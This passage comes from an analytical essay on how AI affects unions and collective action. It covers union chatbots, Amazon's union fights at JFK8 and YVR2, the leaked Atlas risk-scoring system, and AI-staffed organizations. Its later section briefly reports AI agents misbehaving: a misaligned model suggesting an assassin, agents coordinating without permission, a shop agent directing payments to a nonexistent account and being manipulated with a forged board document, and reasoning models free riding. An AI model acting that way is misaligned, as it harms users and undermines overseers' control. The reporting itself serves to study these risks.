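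Employers' resistance matters at least as much as cost. Brooks imagines 600,000 workers starting to organize in a year. He assumes that one in five will end up with a contract if employers fight hard and unions offer little support, and that half will if opposition is moderate and support is ordinary. His percentages are guesses, but the difference is 180,000 workers, almost nine times the gain from AI in the second row above. Employers can use AI in their campaigns too, so unions may not keep all of the gain from AI.

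Unions may also pass up organizing drives that would be worth the money. Voos (1983), in *Union Organizing*, studied American manufacturing unions between 1964 and 1977. She compared the cost of organizing one more employee with the higher wages that existing members earned when more of their industry was unionized, and found that the wage gain was usually larger. But every union member in the industry shares that gain, while the local that runs the campaign pays for it. According to Social Policy's excerpt, locals do about 72 percent of all union spending, so the decision often lies with the people who would bear the cost. Organizing new workers is a collective good for the locals, so each has reason to leave it to the others. Lower costs help, but a local with 500 members would still get only a small share of the benefit.

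### What cheaper administration leaves unsolved

**Confidentiality.** Grievance files contain accusations, disciplinary records and the names of people who complained. When they were scattered across filing cabinets and email accounts, they were hard for anyone to search. Putting them in one database helps stewards but makes a leak more damaging. The TUC warns that an AI tool can also draw its answers from documents that the person asking has no right to open. PCS used only services that guaranteed not to train their models on its chats, and Prospect limited its trial to software that keeps data within its own cloud storage. Neither measure stops a member from passing information to a manager. WorkIt let people ask questions anonymously, which protected nervous workers but also let company spies join. A union could shut spies out by asking for a membership number, but it would then have a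 list of who had asked about what, which it might have to protect.

A teacher who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal could lose her case, and she would reasonably blame the union. NASUWT reduces that risk by letting its chatbot use only approved text, but the chatbot can then answer only questions that the page already covers. A union that lets its software go further needs an adviser to check the answers, which reduces the saving. Members may take harder questions to a general assistant anyway, and it will try to answer them. A union chatbot should probably be judged by how quickly it passes a worried member to a person. The Utility Workers plan to have theirs flag uncertain answers and refer members to a steward.

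Many union employees belong to a staff union, which bargains with the union as their employer. The contracts unions negotiate for their own members are increasingly strict about AI. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the NewsGuild has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions. At the news site Politico, NewsGuild members forced the company into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools, and the company dismantled them. Workers at the game company ZeniMax won a clause requiring AI to support workers, not replace them. A union that replaced its own advisers with a chatbot would have trouble asking an employer for that clause, and its staff would be quick to point this out. The TUC found fear and scepticism about AI among union staff and activists, and overenthusiasm among others.

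If unions therefore promise that no one will lose a job, AI saves them time but not money, and the calculation above holds only if staff spend that time on recruiting. The spokesman for the Washington State union that tested WorkIt wanted officials to answer fewer repetitive questions and do more organizing. But nobody has reported whether they did, and staff who are good at advising members may not want to recruit new ones.

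Members may also object to where the help comes from. The American Federation of Teachers is setting up an AI training centre in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, says the centre will put teachers in charge of how schools use AI. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* quotes Lois Weiner, a teacher and union activist, who complains that leaders decided this without an informed debate among members. Like the foundation grants that paid for the advocacy groups of the 1970s, the companies' money let the leaders proceed without asking members to pay.

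**Disagreement among affiliates.** Software that helps a federation run its branches doesn't remove the conflicts of interest among them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of AI data centres until federal safeguards were in place. National Nurses United backed it, as did unions of professors and flight attendants. The nurses' co-president called the spread of data centres a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. The building trades unions opposed any pause because their members build the centres. Andrea Hsu reported on Labor Day, in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers had asked its 900,000 members to lobby against a pause. In June the president of the AFL-CIO said that she wanted limits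 on AI but that a moratorium was the wrong way to get them.

The two sides also disagree about the facts. Sanders's chief political adviser says that the construction jobs will be short-lived, while AI destroys many lasting ones. An IBEW official told Hsu that the union has contracts running years into the future, and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment inside the buildings. Better information might narrow that dispute, but an electrician would still have a wage at stake, while a nurse would mostly have a share in a public benefit. By Olson's reasoning, the electricians should be easier to mobilize, and the IBEW has made it easier still by writing posts for its members to publish. AI could write a different post for each electrician and each nurse, so legislators would hear more from both groups.

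The AFL-CIO has few ways to settle such a conflict. By Blanc's figures, it accounts for less than 0.1 percent of union spending, so affiliates probably don't depend on it for many services. A union that dislikes its position can also lobby on its own. The federation has concentrated on demands that divide its members less. In its survey of 1,200 workers about AI, 95 percent wanted people, not software, to decide on hiring, firing and pay.

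## Amazon and the unions in its warehouses

Few employers have resisted unions as hard as Amazon. Its warehouse workers are scattered across hundreds of buildings, and many leave within months. Its managers can respond to a union drive in one building with money, lawyers and data from across the company. The two best-documented union contests in North America are at JFK8 in New York and YVR2 in British Columbia.

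### JFK8, New York

In March 2020 Amazon fired Chris Smalls, an assistant manager at the JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, after he led a protest there about Covid safety. The company said he had broken quarantine rules. The next year he and Derrick Palmer, a friend who still worked in the building, founded the Amazon Labor Union, which had no parent union. Smalls talked to workers at the bus stop outside while Palmer and others talked to them in the break rooms. In the March 2022 election, the union won by 2,654 votes to 2,131, with about 8,300 people eligible to vote.

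The union won that vote although Amazon had far more money to spend. The New York Times reported that the union had spent about $120,000, raised through online donations. That is about $14 per eligible worker, a tiny fraction of Blanc's average. Amazon's filings with the US Labor Department list $4.3 million for anti-union consultants across the country in 2021 and $14.2 million in 2022. Relying on volunteers doesn't always work, though. A few weeks later the same union lost at LDJ5, a smaller Amazon building across the street, by 618 votes to 380.

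Amazon disputed the JFK8 result, claiming that the union and officials of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had improperly influenced it. SHRM, the professional body for human resources managers, reports that an NLRB regional director certified the union on January 11, 2023, and that Amazon then refused to bargain. American employers usually refuse to bargain when they want a court to review a certification, and the law sets no fine for refusing. The NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain on April 1, 2026, more than three years after the certification. Amazon is still contesting the certification, and argues in a separate lawsuit that the NLRB's structure is unconstitutional. In mid-November 2026 the workers still had no contract.

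Delay hurts a union more where staff turnover is high. In 2021 The New York Times reported that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year. Newcomers account for much of that, and the workers who voted in 2022 may have been more settled. Even if just three in ten of those voters left each year, only about a fifth would still work in the building now. If half the jobs were refilled each year, the union would have to win over about 2,000 newcomers a year to keep a majority, with no contract to show them.

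Amazon tells workers that it already provides much of what the union wants. It says it pays its American warehouse and transport staff more than $23 an hour on average and cut the cost of entry-level health cover to $5 a week this year. Workers get both without paying dues. Fear of unions may have helped produce these improvements. If so, the JFK8 organizers won something for employees who never met them, but nobody can tell how much.

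In June 2024 members of the independent union voted 829 to 14 to join the Teamsters, a national union with lawyers, staff and other Amazon campaigns. Turnout was small for a building with thousands of workers. Their union had won an election on its own, but it could not easily pay for years of litigation.

### YVR2, British Columbia

Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, began organizing the YVR2 warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, in 2024. British Columbia's Labour Relations Board certifies a union without a vote if at least 55 percent of the employees have signed cards, and holds a vote if at least 45 percent have. An employer can therefore weaken a drive by hiring. If 360 of 700 employees have signed, the union has 51 percent and gets a vote. If the company then adds 150 people who haven't signed, the share falls to 42 percent and there is no vote.

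These numbers are invented, but the board found that Amazon had used the tactic. Unifor's *B.C. Labour Board slams Amazon in appeal ruling* reports that the board called it "a deliberate and flagrant attempt" to inflate the employee lists. On July 10, 2025, the board certified Unifor without relying on a vote because it found that Amazon's conduct had made a fair one unlikely. Amazon appealed to the board, lost, and went to the province's Supreme Court.

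Amazon then gave raises to its other workers in the region but not to those at YVR2, a selective incentive against organizing. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reports that the board sided with Unifor over the raises in February 2026 and that Amazon has since increased the workers' pay. Bargaining made little progress. When a mediator asked what should happen next, Unifor chose arbitration and Amazon wanted to keep bargaining.

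In August the board ordered arbitration of the first contract because it believed Amazon's persistent illegal conduct had stalled the talks. In *The Odyssey*, Doorey is amused that Amazon's arguments against the order included workers' fundamental right to strike.

The arbitrator imposed a three-year contract on November 13, 2026, the first for Amazon workers in North America. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) says it covers 800 people and raises hourly pay to C$29 by its end. It also provides up to 18 weeks' severance pay and an extra week of vacation after ten years' service. Amazon replied that most of the terms resembled what workers already had. According to the Associated Press' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract*, the company also objected that everyone in the unit must join the union and pay dues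 of up to C$1,064 in the first year, which could leave some with less take-home pay than before. Those dues come to about 51 cents an hour for a full-time worker, so whether take-home pay falls depends on the size of the first raise.

Compulsory membership solves the free-rider problem inside YVR2 by the method Olson thought most important. But Amazon fairly complains that its employees never voted on the contract, and nobody has counted how many of them want the union. Some have applied to remove it. The board has held a vote on their application but sealed the ballots while it decides whether Amazon's conduct tainted the application. If the board lets the application proceed and the workers have voted against Unifor, the contract ends. Amazon has also asked the court to suspend the contract until then and to overturn the arbitration order. The contract was still in force in late November,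 according to Unifor's *Amazon workers head into peak season with a union contract* (2026).

British Columbia's law explains most of the difference between the two sites. The provincial board could certify a union despite the employer's interference and then order a contract, which the NLRB has not been able to do at JFK8. Unifor could also afford the contest. At C$1,064 each, 700 workers would pay at most about C$745,000 a year in dues. They presumably paid nothing before the contract, so the union's more than 300,000 other members covered the cost for over two years. But the law can't supply local support. The labour scholar Adam King, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Historic Breakthrough' for Amazon Warehouse Workers Celebrated on Black Friday*, thinks the result depends on whether workers can turn their contractual rights "into collective strength".

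Amazon could also leave, as it did in Quebec. In May 2024, a union belonging to the CSN, a Quebec labour federation, won certification for about 230 workers at a warehouse in Laval, and bargaining began that July. In January 2025, Amazon announced that it would close all seven of its warehouses in the province and hand the work to contractors. The CSN says the closures were a response to the union. Amazon denies this, and a tribunal is hearing the case. Closing YVR2 to escape the union would be illegal, but a tribunal would have to establish that motive, probably after the workers had lost their jobs.

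### Atlas, a risk score for each warehouse

The YVR2 dispute also made Amazon's internal training documents public. Sagan reported on them in June 2026, after the board refused to let Unifor use them as evidence because the union's complaints did not mention training. Unifor later gave copies to Truthout, and in October the British news site openDemocracy reported on the warehouses in England that appear in them. Part of the material describes Atlas, a system that rates each warehouse's risk of union activity.

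Truthout's *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* gives the fullest account of how Atlas works. Atlas combines hundreds of data points about a building, including injuries, staff turnover, the local minimum wage, nearby union activity and indoor temperature. It also uses comments from Amazon's internal message board, workers' answers to daily on-screen questions, and Reddit posts. Software picks out common phrases and measures how other workers respond to them. Managers record organizing activity and give each event a severity score. Signing a union card and striking both count as high severity.

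Atlas uses this to give the building a score between 100 and 900, with lower scores meaning higher risk. Amazon sorts the buildings into five tiers. It sees no immediate risk in Tier 5, and considers union activity "highly probable" in Tier 2 and "imminent" in Tier 1. The 2024 documents put 16 warehouses in Tier 1. Fourteen were in the United States and Canada, including YVR2 and LDJ5, where the main complaints were about bathroom breaks, rest breaks, equipment, managers and heat. The other two were BHX4 in Coventry and EMA4 in Sutton Coldfield, where workers had been organizing with the GMB union.

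According to Portside's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses To Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026), the stated uses of the predictions are to guide staffing, plan resources and "mitigate risks" without hurting productivity or profits. Etailment's *Amazon* (2026) reports that an employee relations team is supposed to arrive within 24 hours when a building reaches Tier 1. The team tries to gain the trust of undecided workers and of employees others listen to. The training material also includes instructions to managers not to threaten, interrogate or spy on anyone.

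The GMB organizer Rachel Fagan called the disclosure "a shocking revelation" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system*. The union asked the British government to get answers from the company. Amazon says that Atlas shows where workers need more support, that it works only at the level of a site or building, that it does not track any employee's opinions or union membership, and that the company doesn't use it to counter unions. Amazon has also reportedly said that it no longer uses the name Atlas and that the system is not currently in use in Britain.

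Amazon's statement about individuals may be true, but it doesn't answer the main concern. American unions usually organize one building at a time, so a company needs only a building's score to decide where to send its team. The scores are also based on what individuals did, such as posting a comment or signing a card. Amazon's denial that it uses Atlas against unions is harder to accept, because in the documents Amazon describes Atlas as a way to evaluate "labor union targets", among other things. CSN's *Procès d'Amazon : les tentatives de syndicalisation étaient surveillées* (2026) reports that an Amazon manager conceded in court that card signing could move a site from 5 to 1 on a similar scale.

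Both purposes can be real. A manager who learns that a building is too hot may fix the fans, which helps the workers and gives them one less reason to organize. American law generally forbids an employer to grant benefits in order to defeat a drive already under way, but the company can fix what it likes before one starts. Early warning therefore gives it a chance to do so, as well as a few extra weeks to prepare.

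The documents show much less about AI. Counting keywords and adding up weighted points doesn't require a recent model, and Amazon was planning something similar before chatbots became common. Recode's *Leaked confidential Amazon memo reveals new software to track unions* describes a February 2020 memo that proposed spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to map about 40 kinds of data, roughly half of them about unions or employee grievances. A former head of Amazon's HR platforms has since written on LinkedIn that his department used machine learning to predict risk for every building. That suggests the system has grown, but people tend to present their work favorably on LinkedIn.

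There is also no evidence that Atlas predicts accurately, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Accused of Using AI to Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise* points out. A Tier 1 rating partly reflects past organizing. YVR2's drive began in 2024 and workers at EMA4 had already been on strike, so any local manager could have put those two buildings on the list. A fair test would check whether buildings rated Tier 2 in 2024, where organizing was not yet obvious, were more likely to have a union drive within two years than buildings in Tiers 4 and 5.

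In July 2024, about 2,600 people at Amazon's BHX4 warehouse in Coventry voted on whether the company should recognize the GMB, and the union fell 28 votes short. Gerke's *KI-Überwachung* reports that the GMB and the legal campaign group Foxglove accuse Amazon of hiring many non-members before the vote and giving out QR codes for cancelling GMB membership. Two workers plan to sue with Foxglove's help. A small advantage, such as better information about which workers were undecided, could have changed the result, but no published evidence connects Atlas to the outcome.

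### A study of digital union-busting

In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in how employers use technology against unions. They collected 142 documents about organizing at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including news reports, NLRB files and workers' own accounts. The title lists four tactics they found in all three cases: watching workers, keeping them apart, flooding them with the employer's message, and replacing them when they strike.

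Steffens, testifying to a US House committee, cited a study that found Amazon had monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private, while workers in Bessemer, Alabama, were organizing. 404 Media's *Amazon’s AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing* describes interviews in Britain in which employees at robotic warehouses told an Oxford research team they felt more isolated. Unifor complained of anti-union messages on internal systems at YVR2. When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in 2024, a dean suggested that their professors might use generative AI to help run discussions.

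Reiber and colleagues counted 33 instances of surveillance, 24 of employers flooding workers with messages, and 19 each of the other two tactics. These numbers reflect what journalists and organizers chose to write about, so they don't show how common the tactics are. The researchers picked cases where reporters had already found that technology played a significant part, and they did not search for employers' accounts. The paper acknowledges that the lead researcher helped to organize at Boston University. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show that any of the tactics changed a result.

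The researchers first included stalling as a fifth tactic but dropped it because they found little sign of employers using technology to do it. Yet at JFK8, the best-known American case, delay has done more than anything else to keep workers without a contract, and it came through a legal procedure available to any company that can pay its lawyers.

### Other employers

Most employers are probably much less prepared than Amazon. *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready* (Colletta, 2026) reports on a survey by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. Littler sees a gap between the union interest that AI is creating at work and employers' readiness to respond. The 9 percent figure calls for some caution because Littler sells the kind of advice that unready employers would buy. A low figure is still plausible, since so few private-sector workers are unionized that many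 managers have never faced a union drive.

Cheaper AI would therefore change more for these other employers than for Amazon. A regional hospital group could not have justified the budget in the 2020 memo, but it may soon be able to have a general-purpose model read its staff surveys and list the sites where people sound angriest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, expects AI to make such tactics cheaper and more effective. Its *Who's Got the Power* (2026) adds that no federal privacy law adequately protects workers from them.

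### What cheaper AI could change

| Stage | What mattered most | What cheaper AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| JFK8 vote, 2022 | Workers talking to colleagues | Warn the company earlier; translate and answer questions for the union |
| JFK8 since the vote | Legal delay and staff turnover | Cut both sides' drafting costs; help the union keep track of newcomers |
| YVR2 certification | Hiring by Amazon, then the board's remedy | Help the union or the board spot unusual hiring, if they can get the data |
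| YVR2 contract | The power to order arbitration | Very little |
| Coventry vote, 2024 | 28 votes | Help either side find undecided workers |
| Quebec closures | Amazon's ability to move the work | Make it easier to run a site with fewer people |

A union could catch up most cheaply on information. Some of what Atlas uses is public, including Reddit posts, local wages and the injury figures that large workplaces have to report and the US government publishes. A union with a modest budget could use these to rank buildings itself and send organizers to the most promising. It would still lack the message board, the daily survey answers and the managers' notes. In an American drive, it also normally gets a full list of the workers only after the NLRB has ordered an election, though California's drivers got their list much earlier.

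Amazon had plenty of money for consultants, so lower costs wouldn't have let it do much more at JFK8. They would have mattered more to the Amazon Labor Union, which had $120,000 and might have been able to handle more of its own paperwork before it needed the Teamsters. It would still have needed lawyers to appear in court.

Legal delays might get worse. Software can draft an appeal in an afternoon, but the board and the courts have to read it, and neither has many more staff than before. If both sides file more, cases take longer, which helps the side that gains from waiting, as Amazon does at JFK8. Legislators could offset this with deadlines, as California has done for first contracts with its ride-hailing drivers.

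It is harder to judge whether AI would help the union cope with turnover. An assistant could greet every new worker in their own language, explain the union and invite them to a meeting, saving volunteers much repetition. But the union won the vote at JFK8 largely through people who worked in the building and talked to those beside them. If half the staff change every year, someone has to start those conversations again with people who may not expect to stay. Robots may reduce the number of workers the union has to reach, but a company that needs fewer people to move parcels also has less to fear from a strike.

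## Organizations staffed by AI agents

Amazon has to recruit, pay and supervise the managers, consultants and lawyers it uses to fight unions. An AI-staffed organization would have much less of this work to do. Its director could start a thousand copies of one agent in the morning and shut them down in the evening. Such an organization might outcompete an association whose million members all have good AI tools, unless the members hold something agents can't supply.

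### Staff with no reason to free ride

Economists usually explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything by saying that firms get harder to run as they grow, because managers can't pass on all they know and employees need supervision. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think these limits come from human nature and may not apply to AI. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle set agents' goals so that they don't shirk.

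If that is right, the organization doesn't need selective incentives for its staff, because AI agents have no money or free time of their own. In Olson's terms, it is a privileged group with one member, the director.

A company staffed by AI agents can also install an improvement to one agent in all the others, whereas a union that trains an excellent recruiter has to train the next one almost from scratch. Hadfield and Koh add that agents generate data as they work, which the company can use to improve them, so its costs may keep falling as it grows. They also describe a model in which cheaper coordination suddenly turns an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries. They caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power.

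### Headquarters or the branch?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because much of the knowledge they would need is held by people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens this argument because software can record much of what a local manager knows, and a central system can process far more of it than a human executive could.

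Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers. Headquarters can keep track of only *K* of the local units at a time. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone could realize a fraction α of what her effort is worth in partnership with headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

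Suppose there are 100 branches and α is one half. If headquarters can follow only ten branches, coordination has to multiply the value of local effort by about 15 before the condition holds. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. Central ownership can also win when the condition fails, so these numbers indicate only the direction of change.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retail has since become far more concentrated, but cheap transport and private equity also contributed to that.

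The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can move in the other direction. He points out that the scarce skills in a franchise are often at headquarters, in marketing and supply, while local managers follow a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could do her own demand forecasting and leave the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. *The Headless Firm* (2026) similarly argues that firms may shrink if agents make it cheap to find suppliers, negotiate with them and enforce contracts.

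If Goldfarb is right, the branches of a federation could benefit, because a branch secretary could draw on skills that only the national office used to have and might need that office less. But he explains how one person can do without a large organization, whereas the free-rider problem arises when a large group of people need something together. His example, the online sales platform Shopify, has helped many small sellers compete with big retailers, but it hasn't given any of them a reason to pay for a lobby.

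Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People still read faces and voices and cope with rare situations better than machines do. An organizer who notices that a colleague has gone quiet is using that kind of knowledge, and the colleague may not want a central system to record it.

### Lost context, copied mistakes and the wrong aim

*Beyond the Sum* (2025) claims that agents can share what they know "perfectly through software". Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, gives reasons to doubt it. When one agent hands work to another, it usually passes on a summary, which the second agent may treat as complete. An agent reviewing another's work is likely to miss its mistakes if both run on the same model. A committee of such agents can agree unanimously without any of them checking the facts.

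Liu simulated 8,000 office-style tasks and assigned each one to seven arrangements of agents. Compared with a single agent, a committee that debated in ordinary prose was 24 percentage points less likely to succeed, and a manager with subordinates was 12 points less likely. Agents that wrote to a shared workspace were 19 points more likely to succeed. Arrangements that imitated human organizations generally did badly, and the debate arrangement worked best with only one agent, when there was no debate.

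The simulation's results depend heavily on the overhead that Liu built into it, so the small test with real models is a useful check. Three commercial models completed every task when they worked alone, with an average quality score of 92 out of 100. The shared workspace raised quality to 94 but cut Liu's efficiency score, which accounts for the overhead of handoffs and checking, from 81 to 45. The test had only 12 runs of each arrangement and used fairly small models and short tasks. A long political campaign might benefit from a division of labour that doesn't help with a short legal review.

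Because agents are easy to copy, their mistakes are also harder to contain. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how one agent can invent a fact, a second can write it into a shared document, and others can then base decisions on it. An organization that runs 50 copies of one agent may misread the same clause 50 times, whereas a federation whose 50 state bodies each read a bill separately will make different errors, and some of those bodies will notice what the others missed.

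An organization staffed by AI agents may also pursue the wrong aim. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions for an AI agent to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation. Developers train agents on goals that they can measure, and can't be sure what goals the agents have learned. In one experiment that they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Agents also coordinated with one another without permission during a 2026 OpenAI test. The organization may therefore still need supervisors, and paying them would reduce its advantage.

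The choice of model could greatly affect how an AI-staffed organization behaves. Fortune (2026) reports that the company Emergence left agents to run simulated societies. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude formed a stable democracy with no crime, while those based on xAI's Grok committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. A simulated town is very different from a lobbying firm, but a director who changed AI suppliers might find that the staff behaved quite differently under the same rules.

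### What trials have found

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, a trial called Project Vend. Anthropic reported that Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the failure but expect a future version to do much better.

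That December, Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had mostly eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. It credited fixed procedures, such as checking prices before quoting them, more than the second agent it had added as a manager. The Wall Street Journal hosted a similar shop in its newsroom, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its inventory, at one point using a forged document purportedly from the company's board. An AI-staffed lobby would face opponents with stronger motives than those reporters had, including some with their own AI tools.

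McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37 percent. A firm can scale up agents in one department and still employ thousands of people, so the survey doesn't show how many organizations rely mainly on agents, and there may be very few.

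Lobbies and associations also have to persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint, and a donation is a smaller commitment than years of membership. Still, this finding is the best reason to doubt the assumption, in the table of organizing costs above, that AI saves nothing on conversations. If AI halved the assumed $1,100 that unions spend talking to each worker, the cost per worker would fall from $2,200 to $1,650. The savings would then offset more than a third of the yearly decline in private-sector union density, instead of a sixth.

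Employers could use the same persuader to talk workers out of joining, though. Unlike someone giving to charity, a worker may fear for her job if she joins, so she may want to hear from someone who would share that risk.

Persuasion also requires an audience. In the AI Village, a public project that gives agents computers and a common task, agents from several companies tried to raise money for Doctors Without Borders in 2026. Partway through the campaign, an update from Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported $115 from three supporters. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares this effort with the previous year's, when weaker models raised more, and warns that the Village isn't a controlled experiment. The agents could write and publish around the clock, but the public had little reason to notice them. They also had no members or friends to ask, whereas a union branch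 begins with people who already see one another every day.

AI agents may free ride when each has its own payoff. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated public goods games, in which each model could choose a group that punished low contributors or one that didn't. Several ordinary models sustained high contributions, but some models trained to reason at length before answering contributed little. The groups were small and the models are now old. Still, the result suggests that a director who gives each agent its own target, such as the number of clients it signs up, could recreate among her staff the free riding that an organization of agents was supposed to avoid.

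### Can personal agents organize their owners?

Members of an association could have agents too. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects everyone to have a personal agent that knows her preferences and negotiates for her. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. In his example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a common price. He calls this coalition a "digital union" and says it would solve the collective action problem.

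If the residents had a legal right to refuse the pollution, the factory would have to pay them. At a price of $1 million, each resident would receive $100, which the coalition could withhold from anyone who hadn't joined, so the payment would be a selective incentive. If the factory had the right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it to stop. The cleaner air would then be a collective good, and a faithful personal agent would advise its owner to keep her money. Krier acknowledges that somebody has to decide who starts with which right, and leaves that choice to democratic politics. So the residents may first have to organize without the payment as an incentive, and win the right politically, before their agents can sell it.

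Holdouts are another difficulty, because each resident might claim that the smoke bothers her more than it does. Krier suggests that residents enter their minimum price privately and let software make a single offer to the factory, so that anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal. But in a large group, one person's exaggeration rarely determines whether the deal goes through. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when each person has a veto and only she knows her true price, the chance of a worthwhile deal falls towards zero as the group grows, whatever voluntary rules it adopts. Agents can make such rules easier to run but can't remove the motive to exaggerate. Krier's other remedy, a fee that rises with the price a person claims, would reduce that motive, but someone would need the power to charge the fee.

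Agents could in theory make promises that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that read each other's code before they act. Two such programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because each can verify that the other will cooperate if it does. A million members might therefore use agents that pay only if they can verify that 80 percent of the others will. That would make a conditional pledge easier to trust, but it wouldn't answer Olson's objection, because anyone could still choose an agent that never pays.

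Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make search and bargaining much easier, but they stress that it matters who owns the agent. A user might bring her own or borrow one from a platform, which they compare to borrowing shoes at a bowling alley. A borrowed agent may steer her towards whatever suits the platform. An employee might borrow hers from her employer, and asking that agent how to start a union would be risky. Agents may also negotiate better when they use more computing power, in which case the richer side could buy better results. And if everyone can apply for every job or object to every plan without effort, the people who read the applications and objections will be overwhelmed.

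In June 2026, in the one sizeable field test so far, the organizers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in northern California, gave participants personal agents that could arrange meetings and take part in community decisions. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* says Krier's essay helped inspire the test. According to the newsletter nsnodes, 239 agents considered 9,688 possible introductions and produced 147 that people accepted, or about 1.5 percent. They also ran 82 simulations of how to spend a $10,000 community fund. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* lists the program's themes as technology, science, art, health and community experiments, so participants were probably keener on such tools than most people. Introducing people is part of the work of organizing, and the agents seem to have reduced that work.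 But the fund already existed, so the test didn't show whether agents can get their owners to pay into one.

Personal agents that set prices together for self-employed people would also run into the antitrust limits on independent sellers.

### A contest between $3 million and $27 million

A simple model of political contests makes the effect of cheaper work easier to see. Suppose that an association spends *A*, an AI-staffed organization spends *B*, and the association's chance of winning is its share of the total:

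*p* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the association spends $3 million and the organization spends $27 million, the association has a 10 percent chance of winning. If AI makes both ten times as productive, they can do work that used to cost $30 million and $270 million, and the association's chance is still 10 percent.

| Case | Association's work, at old prices | Organization's work, at old prices | Association's chance |
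|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 million | $27 million | 10% |
| Both ten times as productive | $30 million | $270 million | 10% |
| Association five times, organization ten times | $15 million | $270 million | 5% |
| Association ten times, organization five times | $30 million | $135 million | 18% |

The outcome depends on which side gains more from AI. The AI-staffed organization has advantages because it can reorganize without a vote and doesn't have to persuade branch officers to change their habits. But the association might gain more if it had been doing the work badly, as volunteer-run groups without analysts often do.

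The same model shows how much free riding weakens a large group. In the opening example, a million people each stood to gain $50, and the organization stood to gain $20 million by stopping them. If each person gave only as much as was in her own financial interest, the people would together spend $1 for every $400,000 the organization spent, the same ratio as $50 to $20 million. If they could act as one, with $50 million at stake, they would win about 71 percent of the time. Making both sides more productive changes neither result.

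A levy changes the result. If 300,000 members each paid $10, the association would have $3 million. The organization's best reply would be to spend about $4.7 million, and the association would win 39 percent of the time. Larger opponents respond more strongly. An opponent would have reason to spend $27 million against the association's $3 million only if about $300 million were at stake. If the association then doubled its budget to $6 million, the opponent would raise its own to about $36 million, and the association's chance of winning would rise only from 10 to 14 percent.

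Cheaper work can help the smaller side much more when a political tactic has a fixed cost. Suppose a legal challenge used to cost $5 million, so the association, with $3 million, couldn't bring one. If AI cuts the cost to $0.5 million, the association can sue and still have $2.5 million for lobbying. Say the case has a 30 percent chance of settling the matter in its favour, and the lobbying contest decides it otherwise. With $2.5 million against $27 million, the association would win that contest 8 percent of the time, so its overall chance would be about 36 percent.

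That example assumes that the organization doesn't change its behavior, but it could afford five cases before and can now afford 54. If each case costs the association $100,000 to answer, all 54 would cost $5.4 million, more than its whole budget. The gain is most secure where the larger side had already bought everything useful and where courts penalize weak claims. A tenfold saving may also be optimistic, since courts still require a lawyer to appear and witnesses to be available.

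### What only members can supply

In the model, money can buy every resource that matters. In real contests, some of the most effective resources belong to people, so an organization without members has to buy or fake them.

Only citizens can vote, so an AI-staffed organization has to influence them from outside. An association can ask its own members for their votes, and they may already trust it. Getting them to the polls is another collective action problem, but each member has to give an hour rather than $10 a year. Persuasive AI weakens this advantage by letting a rival talk to the same voters individually.

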